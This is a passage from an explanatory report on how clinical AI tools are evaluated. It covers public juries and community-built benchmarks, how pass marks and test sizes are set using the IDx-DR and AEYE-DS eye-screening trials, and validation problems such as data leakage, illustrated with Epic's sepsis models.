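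These workshops had direct access to a decision-maker, which most public engagement lacks. In MHRA (2026), a news story from June, the Commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, said the research would "directly influence" its recommendations. Several of the participants' priorities, including monitoring and human oversight, appear in the published summaries. But the workshops produced only a principle for setting pass marks, not a figure. An evaluator would still have to measure how well clinicians do a given task when they have enough time, and decide what "as good as" means if the tool is better at one kind of case and worse at another.

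The Michigan deliberations were about a label for AI tools, like those on food and medicines. *Building Trust* (2026) describes five online sessions in 2024 with 159 participants. Each participant received $200 for a session of five and a half hours. The organisers deliberately recruited from communities that health research often misses. About a third of participants were Black and a fifth had Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds. The results therefore don't represent Michigan as a whole, but a representative sample of 159 would have included only a few people from the smaller groups.

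Participants heard presentations, discussed their hopes and worries in groups of six to eight, and designed a label together. In a survey afterwards, each person could divide 21 points among ten kinds of information. The top five were:

| What people wanted to know about a tool | Points |
|---|---|
| How it protects my privacy | 500 |
| Whether it works for all patients, regardless of gender, race, ethnicity, age or disability | 439 |
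| Whether it meets industry standards for safety and effectiveness | 432 |
| How it is used in my care | 422 |
| Whether it improves health | 410 |

Many participants saw less need for safety information on the label because they assumed that someone would have thoroughly evaluated a tool's safety before anyone used it. This doesn't mean that people care more about privacy than about safety. The assumption that safety has been thoroughly evaluated is also wrong for some tools. Putting "meets industry standards" on the label would mean little for a generative tool, since the Consumer Technology Association told the FDA that no standardised protocols exist for proving that such tools are accurate.

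The organisers had drawn up the ten options from policy documents, earlier research and 29 interviews. Participants suggested others, including who funded the tool, who is liable, and how it compares with ordinary care from a professional. The last is the most useful for an evaluation because it requires a result and a comparison. But participants could give points only to the ten preset options, and the researchers based their prototype label on those points. The deliberations therefore shaped a proposed label but did not change the criteria or pass mark for any tool.

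Citizens' juries give people more time and let them write their own conclusions. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on a jury of 30 that considered when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people (1.8%) replied, and the agency selected jurors from this group to match the population by age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. The process lasted 18 days, including three in Sydney, and each juror received A$1,015. Jurors watched talks by four experts, questioned the experts, and drafted their own recommendations, each of which needed 24 votes to pass.

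The jury passed 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. It wanted a national charter for AI in healthcare and an independent body to make decisions. It also called for rigorous evaluation, including checks for performance and bias in local populations before a health service buys a tool. One lay juror objected to making diverse training data compulsory and raised the good technical point that a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

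The response rate was 1.8%, so the jurors were probably more civic-minded and more interested in AI than their neighbours, as Carter and colleagues acknowledge. Matching jurors to the census by age and education does not remove this bias. Nor would a larger jury, and more people in it would leave the talking to others. A jury this size can bring out concerns and reasons that experts have missed, but a vote of 24 to 6 does not measure public opinion.

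The Australian recommendations contain no pass marks and changed no tool's criteria. The same is true of the recommendations from an Irish jury of 24 people. Its 25 recommendations included a statutory regulator for health AI, The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports. Juries give broad answers when they are asked broad questions. Carter and colleagues mention two British juries in 2019 that were asked a narrower question, whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. The jurors chose accuracy in health scenarios. A developer deciding between two versions of a tool could use that answer directly, which suggests that juries could also help with pass marks if someone asked them to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

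### Community members who write and score the test

People have more control over a test when they write its questions and mark the answers. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) gave both jobs to chatbot users in India, using a method called Samiksha. Microsoft Research India developed the method in mid-2025 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in AI, and Karya, which provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

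The researchers began by interviewing five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They had hoped the organisations would write sample questions with ideal answers, but the staff could only spare time for a few conversations, and they were not paid for those. From their notes, the researchers identified 15 themes and merged them into eight topics:

- access to healthcare
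- injuries and infectious disease
- chronic conditions
- wellness habits
- reproductive health
- maternal health
- children's health
- care of older people

They added a catch-all for everything else. Karya then recruited 15 data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and paid them 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) per question. The workers wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. One is about whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue. Another comes from a woman whose family wants her to have a second child, and who hopes for a vaginal birth after an earlier Caesarean. In a third, the older women at home advise breastfeeding straight after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A translated medical exam probably wouldn't include any of these questions.

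The questions have gaps, though. The researchers' examples influenced what people wrote, so a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The workers also tended to ask for information and seldom described anything urgent, so a model could do well on Samiksha and still be bad at recognising emergencies. The workers put another 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into all three languages, but the team left these out of the scoring because many made no sense without the rest of the conversation.

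The writers weren't typical of the people the organisations serve, either. They were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and only one had no education beyond high school. The interviews were meant to make up for this, since many such organisations work with poor and rural communities. But the organisations told the researchers that their views were no substitute for input from users.

The interviews also produced the four scoring criteria:

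| Criterion | What the rater has to judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity and fluency | Is the language clear, correct and easy to understand? |
| Helpfulness and relevance | Does the answer address the question and give useful information? |
| Accuracy | Does the information seem trustworthy and correct, going by general knowledge? |
| Completeness and conciseness | Is there enough detail, without repetition or padding? |

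Several of the organisations' requests did not become criteria. They wanted chatbots to begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave things out of their first message. Samiksha tests one question and one answer at a time, so a chatbot can't earn credit for asking. The organisations also wanted a reassuring tone that doesn't dictate, and answers that take account of the user's family. They sometimes disagreed. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer that sends the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers had to settle these conflicts, so the organisations strongly influenced the criteria but did not make the final decisions.

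A group of 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, then rated answers from three language models. For each criterion they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and explained why in a voice note. They also compared answers in pairs. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest average, the Indian model Sarvam-M was a close second, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was last.

The researchers also had two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, score the same answers. The models produced roughly the same ranking as people, but gave nearly every answer close to full marks. On individual answers, their scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with people's scores and about 0.40 with each other's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the paired comparisons, people favoured Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M did not favour its own answers.

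Hamna and colleagues found that people marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak use of the local language, which the automated graders tended to overlook. That is a good reason not to replace people with such a grader here. The low correlation between human and automated scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything, and some of the variation in people's scores may be noise.

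Raters also found accuracy hard to judge, even though they only had to give a general impression, while they felt confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. A lay rating of accuracy measures how believable an answer is, and a fluent wrong answer can be very believable. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety. It makes sense for clinicians to judge whether the advice is right, and for users to judge whether they understand it and could follow it with the money, transport and family they have.

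Of these exercises, Samiksha had the clearest effect on criteria, since community input determined the topics, the questions and much of the scoring. But it has no pass mark, so a developer can learn which of three models people liked best, though not whether that model is good enough to release.

### Recording which input changed which criterion

Hamna and colleagues describe both the interviews and the final criteria, so a reader can trace a request and see whether it became a criterion. Few evaluations allow this. A team can make such tracing routine by keeping a log, most of which could be modelled on the records from the AI-Multiply project and the Turkish trial. AI-Multiply recorded each meeting, who attended, what they discussed and what changed. The Turkish team published a table that matches each contribution to its effect.

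A procedure for a tool's criteria could go as follows:

1. Save a dated copy of the purpose statement, criteria and pass marks before consulting anyone, and tell contributors which parts they can still change.
2. Write down each suggestion in the contributor's own words, with the date, the method (such as a survey or a panel) and the contributor's role, but not their name.
3. Mark the suggestion green, amber or red for feasibility, and say what stands in the way.
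4. Record the decision, who made it and why. If a criterion or pass mark changed, put the old and new wording side by side.
5. Send the log back to the contributors, including the rejected suggestions, and add any objections they make.
6. Close the log before testing starts. Date and explain any later change, and publish the log with the results.

Suppose the maternity team shows its five criteria to a group of women who recently gave birth at the participating clinics. Part of the log might read:

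| Suggestion | Feasible? | Decision and reason | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When you're scared you leave things out. It should ask." | Green | Adopted. A missing detail can change the instruction. | New criterion: if the first message lacks a detail that would change the instruction, the assistant asks for it in at least __% of cases |
| "It's no good telling me to phone the clinic at midnight." | Green | Adopted. The draft criteria ignored opening hours. | New criterion: in at least __% of cases set at night, the answer gives a number that someone will pick up |
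| "It should never miss an emergency." | Amber | Open. The team will show the group how many false alarms come with each level of sensitivity, and ask again before it sets the mark. | None yet |
| "Check whether the hospital took me seriously when I got there." | Red | Not adopted for this test, which uses written cases. The team will raise it when it plans a study with real users. | None |

The third row needs the most attention because it is the only suggestion about a pass mark, and a busy team could easily leave it open until the test is over. The log should give a deadline for every open entry and name the person who must answer it.

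## Setting the pass mark and the size of the test

A developer can set the pass mark at a number someone judges good enough, set it at the level clinicians reach on the same task, or require that patients do better with the tool than under current care. This choice can shift the mark by tens of percentage points. It also affects the kind of test needed, because testing against a fixed number requires only the tool and some cases, while the other two methods also require a comparison with clinicians or current care.

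### A fixed goal: IDx-DR

The standard example of a fixed goal is IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. It checks retinal photographs for more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy so that a primary care clinic can decide who needs an eye specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took better ones, which three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing IDx-DR's output. Both IDx-DR and the readers produced usable results for 819 people.

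| | Stated goal | Value to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both of IDx-DR's results were higher than its goals, as the researchers report, but the trial's success depended on ruling out the lower values in the third column. A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the result. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial showed that IDx-DR catches more than 75% of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%.

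The makers had no earlier approval to copy. In *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char describe starting from ethical principles and basing their evaluation rules on them. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* names the principles as non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The trial's measures reflect non-maleficence and justice more clearly than autonomy. The researchers treated sensitivity as the measure of patient safety, since a patient whose disease is missed may lose their sight, and used specificity to track needless referrals. For justice, they checked whether accuracy varied with sex, race or ethnicity, and found no significant differences.

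None of these principles implies the number 85, though. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, says the thresholds reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". A fuller account appears in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later trial of a handheld version. The FDA led a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions in rounds until they approach agreement, and they set a threshold of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Subtracting margins of 5 and 2.5 points respectively gives 75% and 77.5%. The principles helped the makers decide what to measure, but the numbers came from expert opinion, the regulator and the practical limits of recruitment.

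Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three systems with FDA clearance for this use by mid-2026: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt (cleared in 2020) and AEYE-DS (cleared in 2022 and again in 2024). Their pass marks differed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for AEYE-DS. The FDA's rules for this class of device require developers to report both measures with confidence intervals, but set no minimum for either. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that a 2022 update to IDx-DR had to be equivalent to the previous version, and that the company tested it on stored data from the 2018 trial. Reusing data spares a company from recruiting 900 more people for every update, but doing so repeatedly may lead it to tune the software to that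 test.

A fixed goal is easy to state and easy for outsiders to check, but the number may have little to do with the care patients would otherwise get.

### Parity with clinicians, and with which ones

Basing the pass mark on clinicians' performance avoids holding software to a higher standard than people, although respondents to the Swedish survey in the previous section wanted that higher standard. But the mark depends on which clinicians are chosen. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes directly and caught 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the Wisconsin standard would identify. A developer aiming for parity with ophthalmologists could therefore defend a mark of 35% or 70%.

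Comparisons with clinicians also depend on the conditions the clinicians work under. The handheld version of IDx-DR takes one photograph per eye, with lower contrast and a smaller field of view than the original. In the 2024 trial it caught 79.6% of affected eyes, with a lower bound of 75.1%, so it narrowly passed. The Wisconsin experts caught 67.2% when working from the same photographs and would have failed.

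The FDA suggests comparing generative devices with a panel's consensus or a median clinician, and the two comparisons require different tests. If the panel's consensus is used as the correct answers, the panel scores 100% by definition, so a tool can match its score but not exceed it. To compare a tool with the median clinician, the developer has to give a group of clinicians the same cases, then score both the clinicians and the tool against answers that came from neither of them.

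The source of the right answers can matter more than the pass mark. On the same eyes, the tool's sensitivity was 97.3% when the answers came from experts who saw only the handheld photographs, but 79.6% when they came from wide-field images and a retinal scan. A pass mark of 85% therefore has no clear meaning until the team has decided who or what determines the right answer.

For most tools, the fairest comparison is with the clinician the user would otherwise reach. For the maternity assistant, that is the nurse who answers the clinic's phone, since few users can call a consultant obstetrician at night.

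### Improvement on current care

Some users would otherwise reach nobody. Abràmoff and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes had regular eye examinations. If those people are typical, even a perfect examination would find only about 15% of all cases. The 2024 paper measures this with what it calls *population achieved sensitivity*:

share of all cases found ≈ sensitivity × share of people tested × share of tests that give a result.

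The original tabletop system had 87.2% sensitivity and gave a result for 96.1% of people. The handheld one had 81.5% sensitivity when the researchers counted people instead of eyes, and gave a result for 95.8%. Dividing one product by the other gives

(0.872 × 0.961) / (0.815 × 0.958) ≈ 1.07.

The handheld system will therefore find more disease overall if it reaches at least 7% more people. This is a good argument for a less accurate tool, but a pass mark based only on accuracy would not account for it.

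However, the formula leaves out false alarms and counts a case as found whether or not the patient gets treatment. It also gives all cases the same weight regardless of severity, although the handheld system missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. The researchers say that none of the 14 needed immediate treatment. They list the calculation using this formula among the analyses they had not registered in advance.

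*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* argues that an accurate tool has little value if it does not improve health system outcomes, and the X-ray tool that sorted the queue without speeding up diagnosis supports this. Researchers can test for such improvement directly. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, for example, used a clinic's productivity as the outcome. But this evidence is expensive and arrives late, because the developer has to put the tool into real care to get it. Before then, a team can choose a number based on current care and treat it as a fixed goal.

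Suppose the maternity team gives a batch of written cases to the nurses who answer the clinics' phones, and the median nurse sends 90% of the emergencies to hospital. The team decides to accept an assistant up to five percentage points worse, because it answers immediately at any hour, so the pass mark is 85% sensitivity. The team sets a limit on needless hospital trips in the same way.

### Why the interval has to clear the mark

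The team tests the assistant on 150 emergencies and it catches 135, or 90%. This looks like a pass, but another 150 cases would give a slightly different result, and the team wants to know about all the emergencies the assistant will meet. A common way to calculate the 95% interval for a percentage is the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of emergencies and z is 1.96. For 135 out of 150 the interval runs from about 84% to 94%. True sensitivity could plausibly be below 85%, so the assistant fails. If it catches 270 out of 300, which is also 90%, the interval is about 86% to 93% and it passes.

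A test that is too small will fail many good tools. The table shows what happens to an assistant whose true sensitivity is 90%.

| Emergencies in the test | Fewest it must catch to pass | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 137 | about 35% |
| 300 | 268 | about 69% |
| 600 | 528 | about 95% |

An assistant whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has only about a 2.5% chance of passing at any of these sizes. A larger test therefore mostly helps the developer, by making an assistant with higher sensitivity less likely to fail by chance. It doesn't correct for unrealistic cases or wrong answers in the key, because the interval covers only random variation in which cases are sampled.

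The number of cases needed depends heavily on the gap between the mark and the performance the developer expects. The makers of IDx-DR expected 85% and had to rule out 75%, and calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease. The maternity team has a gap of five points instead of ten, and would need about 410 emergencies for the same chance of success. Finding that many among real users would be slow, because at one emergency per 100 conversations it would take about 41,000 conversations. About a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited people with high blood sugar when they needed more cases. Written cases avoid the slow search but are somewhat less realistic.

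AEYE-DS narrowly met its goal of 82% sensitivity in its first study. The study included 57 people with the disease, and the reported sensitivity of 93% means that AEYE-DS caught 53 of them. The interval runs from 83.3% to 97.2%, so all of it is above the goal. If AEYE-DS had missed one more person, the interval would have started at about 81%. In its two studies with a handheld camera, sensitivity was 92% and 93%, but the intervals started at 79% and 80%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe these results as exceeding 82%, which is true of the percentages but not of the whole intervals.

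The FDA has not said how large a test of a generative device should be. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part of clinical confirmation, and notes that the agency has asked the public for suggestions.

### Harms too rare to appear in the test

The mothers the team consulted asked that the assistant never miss an emergency, but no test can show that it never will. If a tool fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tool that fails 1% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. By the *rule of three*, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

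Under this rule, some published limits require very large tests. To show that a chatbot meets CHAI's limit of 0.01% unsafe conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 conversations in a row without an unsafe one, or about 47,000 if one was unsafe. Someone would also have to read them all, or trust a grader that hardly ever misses an unsafe answer. Design is therefore a better way to handle very rare harms. For example, the team could add a fixed rule that sends anyone who mentions heavy bleeding to hospital, whatever the language model produces.

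### Extra cases for each subgroup

A claim about a subgroup needs enough cases from that subgroup. In the IDx-DR trial, scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The system flagged 16 of them (84%), with a confidence interval of 60% to 97%. Although the overall sample was large, 19 cases were too few to tell whether the tool was very good or poor at detecting this swelling.

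The maternity team's first criterion applies to each of seven symptoms. If the team tests 300 emergencies per symptom, an assistant that truly catches 90% of emergencies for each symptom has a 69% chance of passing each test. Its chance of passing all seven is 0.69⁷, or less than 10%. Testing 600 per symptom raises the chance of passing all seven to about 70%, but clinicians would have to judge 4,200 written emergencies.

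The team could use a smaller test by keeping the 85% mark for all emergencies combined and setting a lower minimum, say 75%, for each symptom. With about 90 emergencies per symptom, or 630 in total, the same assistant would have almost an 80% chance of meeting all seven minimums. But an assistant with 80% sensitivity for one symptom might also pass. The team should therefore keep the 85% minimum for the symptoms where delay is most dangerous, and write more cases for them.

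Spanish needs 630 cases too, but the team can translate the English ones and keep the clinicians' judgements. Similarly, the plan for the 2024 eye trial required at least 200 affected eyes, including at least 20 with severe disease, so that the mix of cases would resemble the one in real clinics.

### Repeated runs

Even tools with fixed outputs can give different answers about the same patient, because no two photographs are identical. For IDx-DR, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. The output never changed for 23 people and changed once for the other. A language model's answer can vary even when the message is identical, so one run per case is not enough. Besides repeating and rewording questions, developers could change the order of the information and try long conversations, two checks that Innolitics lists from the FDA's paper.

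Repeated runs are less informative than new cases. If the team runs 300 emergencies five times each, it gets 1,500 answers, but an assistant that gets a case wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. If ρ is 0.8, the 1,500 answers provide about as much information as 360 separate cases. Treating them as 1,500 separate cases would make the interval far too narrow. The FDA's rules for retinal software similarly require developers to justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent.

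Repeated runs also show whether failures are concentrated in particular cases. An assistant with 90% sensitivity might always fail on the same tenth of cases, or it might fail one time in ten on every case. The average risk to users is the same, but the developer can look for the gap in the first assistant, while the second could fail any user. Running each case only once doesn't reveal which pattern an assistant has. The pass mark should apply to the average over all runs, with a separate limit on the share of cases in which the instruction changes between runs.

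### Marks chosen after the results

Suppose the assistant catches 246 of 300 emergencies, or 82%, with an interval from 77% to 86%. It falls short of a pass mark of 85%. But a team that had not yet chosen a mark could settle on 75%, give a plausible reason for it, and report that the assistant exceeded its target by seven percentage points. Every figure in the report would be correct, but readers could not judge from the result whether the assistant is good enough, because the team could have found a mark to suit almost any score.

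Retesting can have the same effect even when the pass mark doesn't change. An assistant with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% passes about one test in 40. If the team makes a small change to the assistant's instructions after each failure and tries again with new cases, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is about 40%, even if none of the changes helped. The team should report every attempt and keep a final set of cases that it uses only once.

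The IDx-DR trial guarded against both problems. The company locked the software and its decision threshold before the trial, and an outside contractor made sure the company had no access to the system or the results until the data were final. EU law will require developers of high-risk systems to set their thresholds in advance, but it is much easier to check that they did when the system is locked and the plan is on public record.

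Setting the pass mark in advance also lets readers see when a tool misses it and judge the company's explanation. When AEYE-DS used two images per eye instead of one, its specificity fell slightly below the goal the company had already set. In its clearance document, quoted by Innolitics, the company wrote that this "does not involve any risks" because sensitivity was high. That is a weak excuse, since a specificity goal is meant to limit needless referrals, which high sensitivity does not prevent.

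The plan also has to cover tests that produce no result. In the 2024 trial, sensitivity fell from 79.6% to 64.5% when the researchers counted every affected eye with an unusable photograph as a miss. This count is harsh, because the system referred those patients to a specialist anyway, but it turns a pass into a clear failure. The maternity assistant will have a similar problem whenever it asks a follow-up question and the user stops replying. The team decides before testing that an emergency in which the assistant gives no instruction counts as a miss, since a user who is too ill to type still needs to go to hospital.

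## Testing on past records and in silent trials

The maternity team has to write its own test cases because there are no records of patients texting an assistant that doesn't exist yet. The developer of an image reader or a risk score can start from past patients' records, which usually contain both the inputs and what happened next. Testers normally begin with the records the developer already has, which are the easiest to get, then use records from other hospitals, then records from the hospital that wants the tool, and finally run a silent trial on live patients.

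The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no evidence of deployment in 159 of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease.

### Data the developer held back

A developer typically sets aside part of its records, often a fifth, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the part it set aside. This test takes very few resources. It shows whether the model has learned patterns that hold for similar patients or has only memorised the ones in its training data, and a tool that fails isn't worth testing further.

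Passing a test on held-back data is weak evidence that a tool serves its stated purpose, because that data shares the peculiarities of the training data. The two sets may even contain the same people. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 1,643 kidney scans from only 294 children. If a developer splits such a dataset by scan instead of by child, the model can do well by recognising kidneys from its training data.

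Held-back data also can't reveal *leakage*, in which a model learns from information that it won't have in real use. *Prediction Is Not Detection* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists discharge codes, notes that staff wrote later, and test results that clinicians couldn't yet see as sources of leakage. Leakage is easy to introduce because extracts from hospital databases tend to contain the final version of a record, not what was visible when the model would have made its prediction. Hours can pass between taking a blood sample and seeing the result on the ward, so a developer who records the result at the time of the sample gives the model information that clinicians didn't yet have.

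The choice of patients can also leak information. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running models inside hospital record systems, warns about excluding patients for reasons known only later. Suppose the developer of a sepsis tool leaves out everyone who went home within two days. A hospital can't identify those patients on the day of admission, so the tool will have to score them too. The developer prepared the held-back records the same way as the training records, so the test contains the same error.

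### Records from other hospitals

*External validation* tests the tool on patients from places that played no part in its development. It matters whenever a purpose statement covers more than the developer's own hospitals, as nearly all purpose statements do. It also takes more work, because another hospital has to agree to take part, match its records to the tool's inputs, and work out which patients really had the condition.

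Buyers often have little of this evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 AI products on the market that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence and eight had a single validation study. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

A sepsis model from Epic Systems shows why independence matters. Epic makes the software that many US hospitals use to keep their records, and in 2018 it released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 using those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

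Researchers usually judge such scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. In the best-known outside test, Wong, Otles and others (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of cases and 12% of its alarms were real, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues,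 2026).

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) explains that the Michigan team used official diagnostic criteria, while Epic based its definition on treatment for sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could be scored as correct for predicting treatment that doctors had already started.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A good alarm would be especially useful at these hospitals.

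### Predictions made before clinicians acted

An early warning is useful only if it comes before clinicians have worked out the problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether Epic's model gave warnings that early, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score for each stay, then repeated the analysis using only scores from before progressively earlier cut-off times. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

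| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alarm at that stage gave staff practically no information. The usual test of such models, in the second row, did not show this because clinicians had already ordered something in 85% of the sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria.

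Some decline is expected because a record contains less information early in a stay. The cut-off is also imperfect. Some hospitals order lactate tests routinely, so an order doesn't prove that anyone suspected sepsis, and a doctor may have been worried for hours before ordering anything. But the model was meant to warn people early, and its performance before the cut-off is much better evidence of whether it can do that than the AUROC of 0.87 for the whole stay.

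### Two questions about each input

Yang and colleagues generalise from this case, distinguishing leakage from a problem that remains even when every input has the correct timestamp. Unscheduled scans, calls to specialists and more frequent checks by nurses are already in the record when the model runs, so using them isn't leakage. They also carry real information about the patient. But they happen because a clinician is already concerned, so a model that relies on them is partly detecting that concern.

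The paper therefore recommends that hospitals check, before deployment, whether each of a model's inputs resulted from a clinician's existing judgement and whether it will be available at the stage of care, and in the hospital, where the tool is supposed to work. A model that depends on calls to specialists could fail at a small hospital that has none, or on a night shift when nobody has noticed a problem yet.

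The outcome a model predicts can also depend on what clinicians do. Many sepsis models are trained using a research definition called Sepsis-3, which sets the time of onset partly by when staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The survey used few cases, and clinicians are probably more alert when reading a case description than when working on a busy ward. Even so, a model could predict sepsis several hours before the Sepsis-3 onset without giving a good clinician any new information.

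To test a tool that claims to spot deterioration before staff do, Yang and colleagues propose that reviewers first read patient records cut off at set times. Without knowing what happened later, the reviewers judge whether a change in the patient's condition had become recognisable. The developer then checks the model's output against those judgements, and finally compares the time of the alert with the first sign that clinicians had recognised the problem.

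Suppose the reviewers see nothing wrong in a surgical patient's record at 06:00 but see a problem by noon. The tool raises an alert at 14:00, the surgeon orders an unscheduled scan at 18:00, and the diagnosis enters the record at 10:00 the next day. The alert comes 20 hours before the diagnosis is recorded but only four hours before the surgeon orders the scan. An alert at 20:00 would still count as 14 hours early if measured from the diagnosis, although the surgeon would already be investigating.

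*Prediction Is Not Detection* makes an argument about method and analyses no data. Its main evidence comes from Kamran and colleagues. Any hospital has the resources to ask the two questions, but the three tests would take a lot of expert time, and reviewers would need earlier versions of records that many hospitals don't keep. The tests are also unnecessary for a tool with a more modest purpose, such as ranking patients whom doctors are already investigating. Such a tool can be useful, provided that its purpose statement describes that use.

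### Local validation and Epic's second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. An adjusted model differs somewhat from the versions tested at other hospitals, so a hospital that adjusts it can hardly avoid *local validation*, a test on the hospital's own patients. The test has to use records that were not used in the adjustment, preferably more recent ones.

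The new version performs better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran on the same patients without clinicians seeing its predictions. On predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Kamran and colleagues' result therefore no longer describes Epic's current product, although more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

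The results also show that a hospital needs its own data to choose an alert threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis, and each hospital has to decide whether its nurses can handle that many false alarms.

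Local practice also determines how often the tool can give an answer. It cannot produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting those cases as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Local validation mainly requires analysts' time, and a small hospital may have too few cases for a firm result. The test can go wrong in the same ways as any other test on past records, including leakage, and it can't show whether data will reach the model correctly in daily use.

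Wong and colleagues avoided that last problem by using live data, but their hospitals were already showing staff the new model's alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and the model could then appear correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

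### How a silent trial works

During a silent trial, the tool stores its output where the clinicians treating the patients can't see it, so the output can't influence the patients' outcomes. Researchers later compare the output with those outcomes to judge the tool.

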